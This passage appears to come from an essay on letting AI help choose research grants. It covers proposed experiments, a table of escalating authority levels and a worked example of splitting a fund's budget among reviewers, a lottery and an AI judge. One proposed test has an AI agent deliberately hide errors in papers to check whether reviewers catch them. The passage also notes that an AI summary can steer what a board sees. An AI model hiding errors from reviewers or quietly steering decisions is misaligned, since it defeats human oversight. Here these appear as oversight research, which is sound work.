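Evidence could settle some of this dispute, including whether AI can choose good research directions when there is no score to guide it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes, code and meeting records from an early stage of a finished project and asking them to continue the work. If the project ended after the model's training cutoff, researchers could compare the agents' choices with the human team's and with what eventually worked. The case for letting AI steer would be stronger if agents repeatedly avoided the dead ends, and weaker if they succeeded only on projects with a clear metric.

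It also matters whether people can find AI's mistakes. In a second proposed experiment, one team would have an AI agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would look for them with AI help. If reviewers caught nearly all of them, including errors that ran through many papers, much of the case for caution would disappear. If they missed errors that they usually catch in human work, people who want to hand over more would have to explain how anyone could supervise the work.

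The two sides also differ on how much time there is. If AI speeds up capabilities research much more than safety research, delay becomes more dangerous. If governments agree on a pause, or progress slows, funders have time for longer trials. None of this would answer Sikimić's objection, which would stand even if AI made better predictions than people.

### Levels of authority

A funder can start using AI before it has these answers, because it can hand over authority a little at a time. Most funders have handed over little so far. According to DORA's *Navigating AI in funding* (2026), most prohibit AI in scientific triage, though several use it for administrative jobs such as matching applications to assessors.

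| Level | What the AI controls | Evidence to ask for first | How easily the funder can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second opinion | Nothing, as reviewers see its comments only after scoring | Reviewers find most of its criticisms correct | Immediately |
| Extra reviewer | One score among several | It agrees with reviewers about as well as they agree with each other, and passes bias tests | In the next round |
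| Triage | Which proposals get a full review | Reviewers would fund very few of its rejections | Within weeks, if the funder keeps the rejected proposals |
| Choice among finalists | Which close calls get money | Its scores predict results among randomly funded finalists | In the next round, but existing grants run on for years |
| Share of the budget | A fixed number of grants, even if reviewers disagree | The same, for the kinds of proposal that reviewers pass over | In the next round, with the same delay |
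| Agenda | Which topics the funder supports, and by how much | Years of good results from a budget share, and success at choosing directions in past projects | Slowly, because researchers will have left the topics it dropped |

Yusuf suggests exceptions where AI might decide alone with less evidence, such as emergency funding, grants too small to justify an expert's time, and decisions that a funder now makes by lottery. The first two make sense for alignment too. A student who needs a few hundred pounds of computing time would probably prefer an imperfect answer today to a careful one in six months. Replacing a lottery is harder to justify, because the funder would lose the random sample it could use to test whether the AI chooses well.

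AI can also gain more influence than its official level suggests. KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat* describes a British project testing several roles for AI, including a "meta-reviewer" that combines other people's opinions. If a board reads only the AI's summary of 60 reviews, that summary determines which objections the board sees.

### Splitting one year's budget

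Suppose the imaginary alignment fund has £10 million for 20 grants of £500,000 each. Its reviewers decide that 60 of the 200 applications are good enough to fund, and choose 14 of these, at a cost of £7 million. The remaining £3 million is split equally between a lottery, which draws three of the other 46 applications, and an AI judge, which then picks three of the 43 that are left.

To estimate the effect on impact, assume that the reviewers' scores for the 60 proposals follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.2 with eventual impact. The 14 they choose would average 0.26 standard deviations more impact than the pool of 60, and the other 46 would average 0.08 less. The three of those 46 that the AI scores highest would average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean of its scores. If its scores also have a correlation of 0.2 with impact, and are unrelated to the reviewers' scores,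 these three would average 0.2 × 1.9 − 0.08 = 0.30 standard deviations more impact than the pool.

The table shows the average impact of all 20 projects for AI judges of different quality.

| AI judge's correlation with impact | Reviewers pick all 20 | Split budget | AI picks all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0 |
| -0.1 | 0.22 | 0.13 | -0.11 |

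If the AI is as good as the reviewers, the fund loses almost nothing by using the split, because the AI finds enough good proposals that the reviewers missed to make up for the lottery. If the AI is useless, the fund loses about a quarter of the benefit of choosing carefully, while letting the AI pick everything would lose all of it. If the AI is twice as good as the reviewers, the fund gets only about a quarter of the possible gain from the split.

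The downside of awarding a share of the funding by lottery may also shrink. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* reports that only about 5% of proposals for a large EU fellowship scheme now score below its 70% quality threshold, down from about 20%, as AI use has spread. If reviewers can no longer separate proposals as well as they used to, ignoring their scores discards less useful information.

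The fund won't quickly learn whether the AI picks better projects than chance. After four years it would have 12 projects from each group. Even if the AI's projects were 0.38 standard deviations better, the measured difference between groups that small would typically be off by about 0.41 standard deviations, so the fund would again have to pool its results with others'.

The fund could learn much sooner whether the AI narrows the agenda. If the proposals were spread evenly over six topics, three random picks would all be on the same topic only about 2% of the time. If the AI's first three picks were all on one topic, the fund could tell it which projects already had funding and see whether its choices changed. An AI that still chose another experiment based on the same theory would be a poor candidate for setting an agenda, however well it judged individual proposals.

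The fund should let reviewers veto an AI pick that looks dangerous, but not one that they think is weak. If they could veto picks they thought were weak, the AI would end up with projects that the reviewers nearly chose themselves, and the fund would learn little about the AI's judgment.

The table also treats each project's impact as separate, so it leaves out the risk of a persuasive but wrong result misleading the whole field. To limit this risk, the fund could pay an independent team to check the results of the AI-chosen projects before any company relied on them in a safety assessment. At £50,000 per project, the checks would cost £150,000 a year.

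If the AI's choices turned out well, the fund could let it write the call for its £1.5 million in a later round. That would directly test whether it can set an agenda, and the reviewers would still control 70% of the budget.
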